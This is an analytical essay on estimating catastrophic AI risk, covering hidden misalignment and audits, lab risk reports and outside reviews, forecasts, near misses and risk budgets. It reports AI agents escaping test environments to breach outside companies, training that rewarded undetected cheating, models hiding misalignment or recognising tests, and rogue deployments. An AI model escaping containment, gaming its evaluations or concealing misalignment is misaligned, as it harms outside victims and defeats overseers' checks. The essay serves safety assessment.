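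Clean test results are weaker evidence of safety if a model can hide its misalignment. Suppose that before any tests, a developer thinks there is a 5% chance that its model is severely misaligned. The tests detect severe misalignment 90% of the time when it exists and never raise a false alarm. If they find nothing, the chance of severe misalignment falls to about 0.5%. But if the model can hide its misalignment and the tests detect it only 10% of the time, the same clean result lowers the chance only to about 4.5%, which is almost nine times higher.

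Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that neither current capability tests nor auditing games strongly support claims that such assessments are reliable. In an auditing game, one team gives a model a hidden flaw and another team tries to find it. One difficulty is that the flaw is deliberate. Finding it shows that the auditors can detect flaws of that kind, but a flaw that arises naturally in a more capable model might be much harder to detect.

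Redwood Research also points out that a model may need strong covert capabilities to keep misaligned goals through training, which would otherwise tend to expose and remove those goals. If covert capabilities are rare, lasting misalignment should be rare too, but tests would be likely to miss any model that is still misaligned after training. A clean test result would therefore add little evidence of alignment, and the developer's risk estimate would depend almost entirely on how likely it thought covert capabilities were before testing.

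Anthropic acknowledges much of this. Its report lists four main limitations: covert capabilities may be stronger than it believes, evaluation awareness may be more common, dangerous traits may appear suddenly as models grow, and some context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than expected. The first two could undermine several of the other claims at once. The report also includes Claude's own review of the assessment, which may catch mistakes in the reasoning but is poor evidence on whether Claude is deceiving its developer.

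### From "very low" to "low"

In February, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) called this danger "sabotage" and started from the company's prior expectations, based partly on experience with earlier models and the difficulty of producing a subtly misaligned one. Anthropic rated the risk "very low". In August it raised the rating to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Axios adds that Anthropic did not plan to release Model 2 but was not slowing AI development more broadly.

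In a later document about two newer models, Anthropic attributes the change to "increased uncertainty" after the incidents came to light. As in the simulation of cyberattacks, wider uncertainty raises the average estimate of the risk. Suppose the best guess is a 1 in a million chance of catastrophe, and the developer is 90% sure that the true figure is within a factor of ten of that. If its uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the average of the possible values is 2.7 in a million. If the best guess stays the same but the developer is 90% sure only that the true figure is within a factor of 100, the average is about 50 in a million, or 1 in 20,000, which is 19 times higher.

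The two words do not show how much Anthropic's estimate changed. "Low" could mean twice the earlier risk or a hundred times as much. A developer with a limit of 1 in 5,000 might stay well under it after a doubling but could far exceed it after a hundredfold increase.

### What METR found

METR has reviewed Anthropic's assessments since the pilot. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic provided redacted and unredacted drafts. Anthropic argued that its conclusion covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 and would also apply to future models within a specified scope. With this approach, the developer doesn't have to write a new report for every small update, but a reviewer must judge models that do not exist yet.

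The next sabotage report covered a more capable model, Claude Opus 4.6. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it found several of the supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments. It disagreed mainly about how sensitive the alignment assessment was. Evaluation awareness might have weakened the assessment's results, and the assessment had missed some minor misaligned behaviour, so it might have missed more.

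METR said it was more confident in the conclusion because the public had already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. A reviewer can reasonably use this evidence, but the developer did not have it when deciding to release the model. Public use is also less informative about sabotage inside an AI company, where models have different tasks and access, and an unreleased model such as Model 2 has no record of public use.

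METR was more critical of the February report's section on automated research and development. That section addresses the risk that AI could speed up research so much that power shifts abruptly within or between countries, or that people lose control of the technology. Anthropic argued, based partly on a survey about how people used its models, that the risk from Opus 4.6 or any less capable model automating research in any field was very low.

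METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. The survey was small, its questions were too coarse, and their wording might have influenced the answers. METR's earlier research had also shown that people struggle to answer such questions accurately. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR's more basic objection was that AI could speed up research substantially, and so add to the danger, long before it automated research completely.

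METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had relied only on the evidence in the report. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any important field. An estimate can therefore be right even if the argument for it is poor, but this gives a developer little reassurance, because the same argument might have led to the same conclusion about a more dangerous model.

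METR reviewed Anthropic's August report in two parts, with very different levels of access. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or prevent its publication, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change any of their conclusions. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, summarises METR's response as questioning the methodology while affirming that the risk is low.

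The second review, on automated research, drew on extensive non-public data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic's policy defines the relevant change as progress at twice the pace it would have had without AI, and Anthropic had concluded that progress was accelerating but had not yet reached that pace. METR's two findings are consistent because an early warning is useful only if it comes before the risk is high, but if Anthropic was wrong about the threshold, its warning system was late.

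A veto lets a company suppress an unwelcome review, even if the company never uses it. Readers can see the reviews that METR published, but they cannot tell how the possibility of a veto affected what the reviewers wrote. The later arrangement was better in this respect because METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had made redactions and whether any findings depended heavily on the redacted information. Anthropic also deserves some credit for publishing information that invites criticism. thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, was initially sceptical of these reports but came to value them for disclosing alarming details that the company could have withheld.

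METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risk of a rogue deployment, in which AI agents run without their developer's knowledge or permission. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in this pilot study, which covered the agents they use internally. According to URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment* (2026), an online summary, METR considered it plausible that agents could start a minimal rogue deployment but did not think such a deployment would be highly robust. The study considered only how close agents were to taking over directly and quickly, and left out indirect ways of undermining human control.

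That scope is much narrower than Anthropic's. It excludes corrupted training data and poor safety research, which account for several of the eight pathways, so a reassuring finding about direct takeover does not apply to those pathways. Findings in this form can also be criticized for containing no probabilities. "Plausible" might mean a 2% chance to one company and 40% to another. Even a precise probability of a minimal rogue deployment would not be the probability of a catastrophe, because the deployment would also have to survive and do enormous damage.

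### A safety case for training

Anthropic's report covers existing models. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* applied similar reasoning to models still in training. The company proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". The company accepts that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be difficult, because each new level of capability brings complex new behaviour.

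The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes three main areas in which a developer would have to provide evidence. OpenAI's guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and investigations of misaligned behaviour.

| Area | What the developer should be able to show |
|---|---|
| Alignment | Training does not reward cheating, people and AI agents have checked the training data, and the developer tracks whether the model recognises tests and stops above a set level |
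| Containment | The isolated environments withstand repeated attempts by strong models to find weaknesses, as do all services the model can reach |
| Monitoring | A live system catches nearly all misaligned actions, alerts a person on call and can pause the run automatically, and nobody can alter the records afterwards |

OpenAI recommends that automated graders not see the model's step-by-step reasoning. A grader that rewarded or punished the reasoning could teach the model to write reasoning that scores well, which would make the reasoning less useful for detecting problems.

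This is a good list of precautions, but a safety case also needs an argument that the precautions are sufficient. A developer could carry out every item and still not know whether the remaining risk was 1 in 100 or 1 in a million. The level of evaluation awareness that stops a training run would be a numerical limit, but to set it sensibly, the developer would have to know how much a given level of awareness weakens its other evidence. The guidelines also cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of a model by staff or customers.

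By November, OpenAI said that it had introduced safety cases, among other processes, and that it required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. Because it cannot yet fully rely on a model's alignment, it depends heavily on containment during research and trains frontier models without live internet access. Its argument therefore depends less than Anthropic's on a model passing alignment tests. Covert capabilities remain a problem, however, since OpenAI says that monitoring works best when a model's reasoning reveals its intentions.

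### Words or probabilities

The worry that a number gives false precision is especially strong for loss of control. *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, a Breakthrough Journal article by two writers on technology and the environment, urges readers to examine the assumptions behind "seemingly precise" claims of catastrophic risk. It also doubts that AI agents act on motives of their own, though it accepts that software can do terrible damage without any. If nobody can count past cases or fully trust the tests, a figure such as 0.03% is somebody's degree of belief. A company might also choose a figure just below its limit and then look for assumptions that produce it.

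But readers can take the same verbal rating to mean very different probabilities, and the gap grows when a developer multiplies ratings. In Anthropic's scheme, known misalignment certainly exists, so its risk depends on the other two factors, both of which are "low". Suppose one reader takes "low" to mean 1% and another takes it to mean 10%, and both treat the harm factor as the chance that the misalignment would cause a catastrophe if nothing stopped it. The first reader would calculate a risk of 0.01% and the second a risk of 1%. Both could call the result "low" as well, although 0.01% is half the limit of 1 in 5,000 and 1% is 50 times the limit.

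Outside reviews have the same problem. Anthropic and METR both describe the risk from the July models as low, but without numbers, nobody can tell whether they mean the same level of risk. One could have in mind a risk a hundred times higher than the other. METR's criticisms of particular claims would also be more useful if it said how much each one changed its estimate, because a weakness that multiplies the risk by 50 probably should affect a decision, while one that doubles it may not.

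A developer could publish a range instead of a single figure by asking several assessors for their estimates before they discuss them, then reporting the highest and lowest. It could do the same for the claim about covert capabilities. If the estimates ran from 0.001% to 2%, readers would not mistake them for a measurement. The range would also show that the developer had not established that the risk was within a limit of 0.02%, even if most assessors would have called it "low".

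## Testing an estimate against forecasts, incidents and possible error

A range of 0.001% to 2% shows how much a developer's assessors disagree, but they may all have relied on the same evidence and made the same mistake. The developer can test the range by comparing it with outside forecasts and the record of past incidents. It can also estimate the chance that its argument is flawed.

### Forecasts by outsiders

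The best-known outside figures, and the least useful, are the "P(doom)" values that people who work on AI often quote as their probability that AI will end in disaster. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists values from 10–20% (Geoffrey Hinton, a neural network pioneer) to 99.99% (Roman Yampolskiy, a safety researcher). Hinton calls such numbers "a wild guess". People also define "doom" differently, with some meaning extinction and others the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control.

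Surveys can at least ask everyone about the same event and deadline. In late 2025, Saeri and colleagues asked their 272 experts to divide 100 percentage points among five levels of harm for each AI risk they knew about. The experts then saw each other's anonymous answers and reasons, and could revise their own in two more rounds. For 18 of the 24 risks, their average estimate of the probability of a catastrophe within five years was at least 10% if companies and governments kept to their existing practices. With cost-effective safeguards, the average stayed above 10% for five risks and didn't fall below 5% for any.

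| Risk | Existing practices | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18% | 11% |
| Misaligned AI | About 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers | 16.6% | 7% |

Combining these figures would be a mistake because the survey's categories overlap. A biological weapon designed with AI, for example, could count under both of the first two rows. Eighteen risks of 10% would give an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe if they were independent, but Saeri and colleagues did not ask for a combined probability and warn readers not to infer a high one.

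The individual figures may also be too high. Experts rated only the risks in their own field, where they may be especially worried, and between 34 and 163 people rated each risk. Specialists also tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of prediction) do. Forecasting tournaments have produced probabilities of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, but for a much larger catastrophe of 800 million deaths.

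Another panel gives similarly low figures for a disaster of that size. In a Forecasting Research Institute survey, described in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts put the chance of AI directly causing the deaths of more than 10% of the world's population at 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050 (*Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts*, 2026). The institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) also collects forecasts from several AI models, which search the web each week and submit probabilities with their reasons. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) reports that these models put the chance of AI killing about a billion people by 2030 at under 0.5%. This only weakly confirms the human figures, since the models can read the published forecasts.

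A developer can learn more from a narrower question. The institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a study in which 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters estimated the chance that humans would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028, whether or not AI played a part.

| Scenario | Median expert's estimate for the year |
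|---|---|
| No conditions | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems on a written test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and compulsory screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

Subtracting medians gives only a rough estimate, but the last two rows suggest that safeguards would remove about nine-tenths of the risk that AI adds. About 0.1 percentage points would remain, or 1 in 1,000 a year. This remaining risk is five times the invented developer's limit, but it covers all developers together, and the reduction also depends on action by DNA companies.

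Most of these experts expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 did so by April 2025. Forecasters instead overestimated how well novices with AI would do in the laboratory trial described earlier. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 people to predict the trial's results. The median forecast was that 27% of the novices with AI would complete the core tasks, but 5.2% did. Virologists were furthest off, with a median of 40%, while the superforecasters' median was 16%.

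The same 77 people also estimated the risk of a large outbreak in 2028, with a slightly broader definition that included $1 trillion in damage. Their median was 0.3%. When they answered, AI had already passed the virology test that the earlier group had associated with a risk of 1.5%. This suggests that forecasters' answers to "what if" questions are a poor guide to what they will think when the event happens, although the estimates came from different groups and so don't strictly contradict each other. After seeing the trial's results, 26 people lowered their estimates, nine raised them and 30 didn't change them. The median fell to 0.2%.

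The estimates behind these medians vary widely. A quarter of the first estimates were at or below 0.005% and a quarter were at or above 1%, a 200-fold difference. The lower figure is well below a limit of 0.02%, while the upper one is 50 times that limit.

### Objections to the forecasts

Critics object that such numbers look like measurements but don't measure anything. *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* argues that a forecaster can justify a probability by counting similar past events, as car insurers do, or by calculating it from a reliable theory, as astronomers partly can for asteroids. It argues that neither is possible for extinction from AI, so any probability given for it is a personal guess. The essay adds that a government needs reasons it can explain to the public before it restricts what people may do.

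The Breakthrough Journal article on P(doom) criticises the scenarios in a 2025 RAND study of extinction. The study found that AI could plausibly cause extinction by secretly producing potent greenhouse gases, but ruled out extinction by nuclear war because there are too few warheads. The article objects that an AI able to take over enough factories to produce those gases could presumably make more warheads too. It recommends less attention to extinction and more to plausible disasters involving human misuse.

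One reply is that people often have to choose before good probabilities exist. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, whose engineers had no large statistical trials to support their warnings before the launch. The paper argues that doing nothing is also a choice, so decision-makers have to work with rough expert judgements. Collman, Rogero and Brewer, in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, say that sound engineering requires putting a number on one's uncertainty "even if that number is itself a guess". They also want the number to include dangers that nobody has thought of.

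These replies justify making an estimate, but they don't make it accurate. The objections are strongest against using extinction forecasts to justify legislation. They apply less to a developer that uses a forecast of a defined event to check its own work, and the essay on existential risk accepts that forecasts may help companies. Even a well-defined forecast is hard to score, because there will almost certainly be no epidemic in 2028 whether the forecaster says 0.3% or 0.003%. Forecasts of smaller things, such as the results of the laboratory trial, are therefore useful for deciding whom to believe.

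### What a clean record can show

No AI system has yet caused a catastrophe on the scale of the invented developer's limit, but this is much less reassuring than it sounds. Suppose each developer has the same chance p of a catastrophe every year, and n developer-years have passed without one. The probability of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually reject a value of p if it would make the record less than 5% likely, so the highest value they would keep satisfies

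(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

which gives p ≈ 3/n for large n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This is the rule of three, which also lay behind the earlier figure of 150 billion clean trials. To show with 95% confidence that the risk is below 1 in 5,000 a year, one would need

3 × 5,000 = 15,000

developer-years without a catastrophe. The thirteen organisations that had published safety policies by October 2025 would take more than 1,150 years to accumulate them. Three clean years from all thirteen would rule out only risks above about 8% a year.

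The rule also assumes that the risk stays constant. A year of using a weak chatbot gives a developer almost no evidence about an agent that can break into computer networks, so the count should arguably restart with each large increase in capability.

An estimate therefore depends more on prior beliefs than on the record. *unprecedented catastrophes have non canonical probabilities*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that a record without catastrophes can't bring people with different starting assumptions into agreement. Suppose someone thinks annual risks of 1 in 50 and 1 in 5,000 are equally likely. After ten developer-years without a catastrophe, they should still give the higher figure a 45% chance. The record is even weaker evidence about extinction, because nobody would be alive to observe a record that included one.

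### Learning from near misses

Nuclear regulators have the same problem, because serious reactor accidents are too rare to give a reliable rate. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission therefore studies near misses. Its analysts take a real event, such as a pump failure, and enter it into a model of the plant as having already happened. They then calculate the chance that the remaining protections would also have failed, allowing core damage. An event is called a "precursor" if that chance is at least 1 in a million, and a "significant precursor" if it is at least 1 in 1,000.

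A regulator can learn more from a single near miss than from many uneventful years. In 2002, for example, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a deep cavity into the lid of the reactor vessel. No accident had occurred, but the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's analysis put the added chance of core damage at about 6 in 1,000.

The same method applies, in outline, to the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026. Most details in the table come from the Breakthrough Journal. The dates come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident, and the agents' aim comes from METR's investigation.

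| Protection | What happened |
|---|---|
| Training | It rewarded cheating that went undetected |
| Product safeguards | OpenAI had switched them off for the test |
| Isolated test environment | The agents got out |
| Monitoring | OpenAI traced the attack to its agents four days after Hugging Face disclosed it |
| The victim's defences | The agents got in |
| The agents' aim | They seem mainly to have been after information on how the test was scored |

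The first five rows are protections that failed or were missing. The last is closer to luck than to a protection, because nobody had designed the test to make an escape harmless. An analyst would now estimate what a similar breach could have led to. Suppose it had a 1 in 100 chance of reaching a system that lives depend on, and a 1 in 50 chance of then killing more than 50 people before anyone could stop it. The chance of a catastrophe, given the breach, would be

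1/100 × 1/50 = 1/5,000

Under these invented assumptions, one such breach a year would use up the developer's limit. Each breach would be a precursor in the nuclear classification, but not a significant one.

The July breach was one of many. According to the Harvard Gazette, AI agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta broke into hundreds of systems belonging to American and Australian companies and governments in 2026. Anthropic disclosed in late July that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests, some as early as April. Slow detection is therefore a recurring problem, and a risk model built on the assumption that staff will stop an agent within hours needs correcting.

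How much these incidents raise the estimate depends on how analysts count them. If each of 200 breached systems had carried an independent 1 in 5,000 chance of catastrophe, the total chance would be about 4%. But 50 break-ins by one agent using the same technique for the same harmless purpose are not 50 independent chances of catastrophe. Analysts would need to know how the breaches were related, how many agents had been running in total, and how many breaches went unnoticed.

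The Breakthrough Journal argues that people have read too much into such incidents. It says that every prominent case involved models in tests designed to find their limits, and that the agents were repeating tactics their training had rewarded. This is a good reason not to apply the rate of breaches in tests directly to commercial products. But Hugging Face was a real company outside the test, so the developer's estimate has to include the risk from testing. The agents' goals matter mainly for what would happen next, because an agent seeking a better score may stop once it has one, while an agent seeking to keep control of its victim's computers would not.

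Smaller incidents can also show that an estimate is wrong. Harford points out that people can observe small losses of money or life, which may be informative about larger ones. Suppose a developer had modeled a 1% chance per year that its agents would breach an outside company. If four developers each had that risk independently, the chance of all four having a breach in the same year would be 1 in 100 million. After a year like 2026, the developer should reject the 1% estimate. If the true rate is closer to one breach a year, every later figure in its calculation rises about a hundredfold, unless it can show that it has fixed the causes.

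Extrapolating from small harms to large ones is much less certain. If accidents costing at least $1 million happen once a year on average, and frequency is inversely proportional to size, the yearly chance of an accident costing at least $1 billion is about 1 in 1,000. If frequency is inversely proportional to the square root of size, the chance is about 1 in 32. A record that contains only small accidents can't show which pattern holds for catastrophic ones.

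### Errors in the argument itself

A developer may argue that the risk of catastrophe is 1 in a million, but that figure assumes the argument is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to allow for the possibility that it isn't. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

The first term is the risk if the argument is sound, multiplied by the chance that it is. The second is the risk if the argument is flawed, multiplied by the chance of a flaw. Suppose there is a 1% chance of a flaw, and a 1% chance of catastrophe if there is one. The total is

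0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0001

or about 1 in 10,000, a hundred times the developer's figure. Almost all of this comes from the second term, so making the original calculation more precise would hardly change the result.

| Chance of a flaw | Total if a flawed argument means a 0.1% risk | 1% risk | 10% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 91,000 | 1 in 9,900 |
| 1% | 1 in 91,000 | 1 in 9,900 | 1 in 1,000 |
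| 10% | 1 in 9,900 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |

Assuming a 1% chance of a serious flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them were scrutinized as closely as those in top journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. They divide the possible errors into three kinds. The theory may be wrong, as when Lord Kelvin calculated the age of the Earth without knowing about radioactivity. The model may leave something out. Or somebody may make a mistake in the calculation, as happens with 1–2% of drug doses in hospitals.

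An argument about AI can fail in any of these ways. It might wrongly assume that an AI system behaves in use as it does in tests. Its risk model might omit a route to catastrophe, and its calculations might contain a bug, like the programming error in Houlden's work on pausing AI. Long arguments are especially likely to contain an error. Ord and colleagues discuss a safety calculation for a particle collider that took about 30 steps. Even if each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the calculation would have a 0.3% chance of containing one, far more than the risk of 2 in a billion a year that it gave.

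That collider ran for five years before Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed a gap in its safety argument. The argument relied on the Earth and other bodies having survived constant bombardment by cosmic rays, but ignored that nobody would have been alive to observe the Earth's destruction. Their corrected estimate of the risk was still less than 1 in a trillion a year. Finding a flaw in a safety argument therefore does not mean that the danger is real, but until then people had relied on a number with less support than they thought.

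Ord and colleagues accept that uncertainty can also mean a risk is lower than estimated, but they argue that when an argument puts the risk at 1 in a million, almost any replacement figure would be higher. They also argue that their method would not forbid everyday acts such as dropping a pencil, even though this has some unknown chance of ending the world. Without a plausible mechanism, not dropping the pencil is just as likely to end the world, so the two possibilities cancel out. This reasoning does not apply to frontier AI, because developers themselves describe ways it could cause a catastrophe.

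The hardest value to choose is the risk if the argument is flawed. A developer whose argument has failed knows little more than an outsider, so outside forecasts are a reasonable starting point, once the developer has adjusted them for its own share of the risk and the size of harm its limit covers. The chance that the argument is flawed is easier to reduce, because a second, independent argument may still hold if the first fails. If each has a 1% chance of a flaw, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in 10,000, and the total risk in the example falls from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 500,000. Ord and colleagues also recommend having other people repeat the calculations and setting up a separate team to argue that the danger is real.

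### Igniting the atmosphere

Physicists working on the atomic bomb faced a possible error of this kind. In 1942, Edward Teller suggested that the heat of an atomic explosion could start a nuclear reaction in the air that would spread around the world. Robert Oppenheimer took the worry to Arthur Compton, who was directing much of the early research. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence*, Hans Bethe and others then calculated that burning air would not produce energy faster than it lost it, and the first test went ahead in July 1945.

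The Economist's *What are the chances of an AI apocalypse?* describes how Enrico Fermi jokingly offered a bet on the day of the Trinity test about whether the explosion would set fire to the atmosphere and, if so, destroy only New Mexico or the whole world. In 1946, Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the calculations in a Los Alamos report. They concluded that a self-sustaining reaction was unlikely at any temperature, but that further work was highly desirable because the argument was complex and good experimental evidence was lacking.

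None of this produced a probability. The famous figure of about three in a million comes from an interview with Compton that the novelist Pearl Buck published in 1959. In her account, he had decided to stop the project if the chance of destroying the Earth was higher than that, and the calculations came out slightly lower. Bethe later rejected this account, saying that the reaction was impossible and that Buck had misunderstood Compton. The figure may therefore not have been used as a limit or an estimate at the time.

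If three in a million was a limit, it was a very strict one. If a flaw in the physicists' argument would have meant a 1% chance of catastrophe, the chance of a flaw had to be less than 1 in 3,000 to keep the risk below that limit. They understood the physics of air far better than anyone understands advanced AI, but errors still occurred in their field. In the Castle Bravo test of 1954, Los Alamos scientists expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15 because their model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium. The fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

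Physicists have sometimes stated probabilities much lower than three in a million. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that one physicist gave a probability of less than 1 in 10⁴⁰ for a disaster at the Large Hadron Collider. No argument is that reliable, so the number is the probability of disaster if certain assumptions hold, rather than the risk of switching on the machine.

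In 2025, Tegmark, a prominent critic of AI companies, called on them to make an equivalent calculation before building superintelligence. He defined the "Compton constant" as the probability that people will lose control of it, and put it at about 90% himself. The name makes a disputed anecdote sound like a precedent, but he is right that companies should not substitute a feeling of confidence for a calculation. However, Bethe could compare two rates of energy flow, and nobody has a comparable theory of how AI systems behave. A company's Compton constant would therefore be another expert judgement, useful mainly for the assumptions published with it.

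### Turning a range into a decision

After these checks, the developer will probably still have a range, and it needs a rule for comparing that range with its limit. Suppose its best guess is 1 in 20,000 a year, and its uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. The table shows four possible rules, both for a developer that is 90% sure the true value is within a factor of 10 of its guess and for one that is 90% sure only that it is within a factor of 100.

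| Figure to compare with the limit of 1 in 5,000 | Factor of 10 | Factor of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Best guess | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 20,000 |
| Mean | 1 in 7,500 | 1 in 400 |
| 95th percentile | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 200 |
| Best guess with a tenfold safety margin | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 2,000 |

The best guess alone is hard to defend because it stays the same however little the developer knows. The mean weights the worst possibilities by their probability, and US nuclear regulators compare it with their risk guidelines. It is also the right figure for adding up risks, because the mean of a total is the sum of the means, which is not generally true of percentiles.

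The mean still depends on the developer honestly reporting how wide its range is, and it should include the chance that the argument is flawed. With the narrower range, the mean is 1 in 7,500, which is within the limit. Adding a 1% chance that the argument is flawed, with a 1% risk if it is, raises the mean to about 1 in 4,300, which is over the limit.

The 95th percentile is a stricter test because the developer must be 95% confident that the risk is within the limit. It makes sense when a short delay could produce better evidence. A safety margin is simpler and doesn't require a range, but a tenfold margin is too small if the estimate could be wrong by a factor of 100.

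Some analysts would avoid using a single probability. CSET's *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* proposes two measures, belief and plausibility. Roughly, belief is the weight of the evidence that supports a claim, and plausibility is all the weight that doesn't count against it. If 10% of the evidence points to a catastrophe, 60% points away from one and 30% is unclear, belief is 10% and plausibility is 40%. Using both measures separates danger from ignorance, which a single probability combines. But to be sure of meeting a 0.02% limit, a developer would have to bring the plausibility of catastrophe down to 0.02%, which it could hardly ever do with so much unclear evidence.

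For a limit of this kind, the mean with an allowance for error is the most defensible basis for a decision. If the mean is within the limit but the 95th percentile is not, the developer should look for easy ways to learn more before it proceeds. It should choose its decision rule when it sets the limit. Otherwise, with the narrower range in the table, it could approve or reject the same model by switching rules.

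## Budgeting risk alongside compute and staff

Once a developer has a risk limit and a rule for comparing its estimates with that limit, it can budget risk for the year as it budgets computing power and staff. Every release, training run and internal use of a model takes up part of the limit. The people planning a release then have to deal with its risk while they can still change the plan, and they can see what reducing that risk would cost.

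No frontier developer appears to publish a budget of this kind. In February 2025, Campos and colleagues found that no AI developer had explicitly set the overall risk tolerance that such a budget would divide. SaferAI's *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management* suggests that some companies may already do similar calculations internally but not disclose them because numbers seem unserious. This section therefore uses the invented developer to show how a budget could work.

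### Dividing the limit

The hypothetical developer's limit is a 1 in 5,000 chance per year of contributing to an event that kills more than 50 people. If a one-in-a-million chance counts as one unit of risk, the developer has 200 units a year. It first reserves some units for dangers it has not modelled, then divides the rest among its activities.

| Part of the plan | Units |
|---|---|
| Reserve | 50 |
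| Released models | 70 |
| Internal agents, which staff use to write code and run experiments | 50 |
| Training runs, including tests of unfinished models | 30 |
| Total | 200 |

The developer then deducts the estimated risk of each decision from its allotment of 70 units. For a release, it deducts the model's estimated residual risk beforehand. If too few units remain to cover the release, the developer has to add better safeguards, withdraw another model or hold back the release.

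The charge should cover a full year, whatever the date of the decision. Otherwise, a developer could release a model in October that carries 80 units of risk a year, be charged only 20, and discover in January that the model alone exceeds the new year's allotment.

The developer also needs a rule for moving units between activities. *CENTRY* divides an AI system's risk budget among its data, hardware and models, and requires a correction as soon as one of them exceeds its share, even if the total is within the limit. This is stricter than necessary, because if the internal agents use only 30 of their 50 units, the developer could give the other 20 to released models without exceeding its limit. But if teams can count on such transfers, the allotments will have little effect on their plans, so the team that wants the units should not approve the transfer.

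The reserve is the hardest part to size. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell et al., 2025) argues that analysts have not anticipated many of the risks of frontier AI, partly because people tend to infer future dangers from past ones. It proposes combining detailed stories about possible catastrophes with the methods insurers use to put probabilities on losses, while keeping the two tasks independent. A developer could use such stories to move a danger from the reserve to an activity's allotment, where a particular team has to reduce it.

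The unknown risk can exceed the 50 units set aside for it. A 1% chance that the developer's safety argument is flawed, with a 1% chance of catastrophe if it is, adds 100 units by itself. To keep this risk within the reserve, the developer would have to be 99.5% sure of its argument.

### The price of a unit of risk

In the earlier misuse example, the model would add 0.0165 successful cyberattacks a year without safeguards. If the safeguards stop 99.5% of them, 82.5 units of risk remain. That is within the overall limit of 200 units but above the 70 allowed for released models, so the developer has to cut the risk by at least 12.5 more units.

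Suppose the developer has two options, either of which would reduce risk enough. It could monitor customers' use of the model more closely, which would take 4% of its inference compute (the computing power that runs models for customers) and remove 30 units of risk. Or it could assign 25 engineers to improve the safeguards for three months, which would remove 20 units.

To compare the compute with the engineers' time, the developer needs to express both in dollars. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), Anthropic spent $2.38 billion on serving customers in the first half of 2026. At that rate, 4% of a company's spending on serving customers would be about $190 million a year. The engineers would do a little over six years of work between them, which would cost a little over $6 million if, as the table assumes, an engineer costs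 $1 million a year including overheads.

| | Monitoring | Engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Units removed | 30 | 20 |
| Units left | 52.5 | 62.5 |
| Cost | $190 million a year | $6.25 million once |
| Cost per unit in the first year | $6.3 million | $0.3 million |

The engineers are about 20 times cheaper per unit. Monitoring would be the better buy only if an engineer cost more than $20 million a year, so the assumed salary hardly matters. But the engineers need three months, while monitoring could start immediately. The developer could pay for one quarter of monitoring, at about $48 million, and switch it off once the engineers have finished. This would keep the risk below 70 units throughout, at less than a third of the cost of monitoring for a year.

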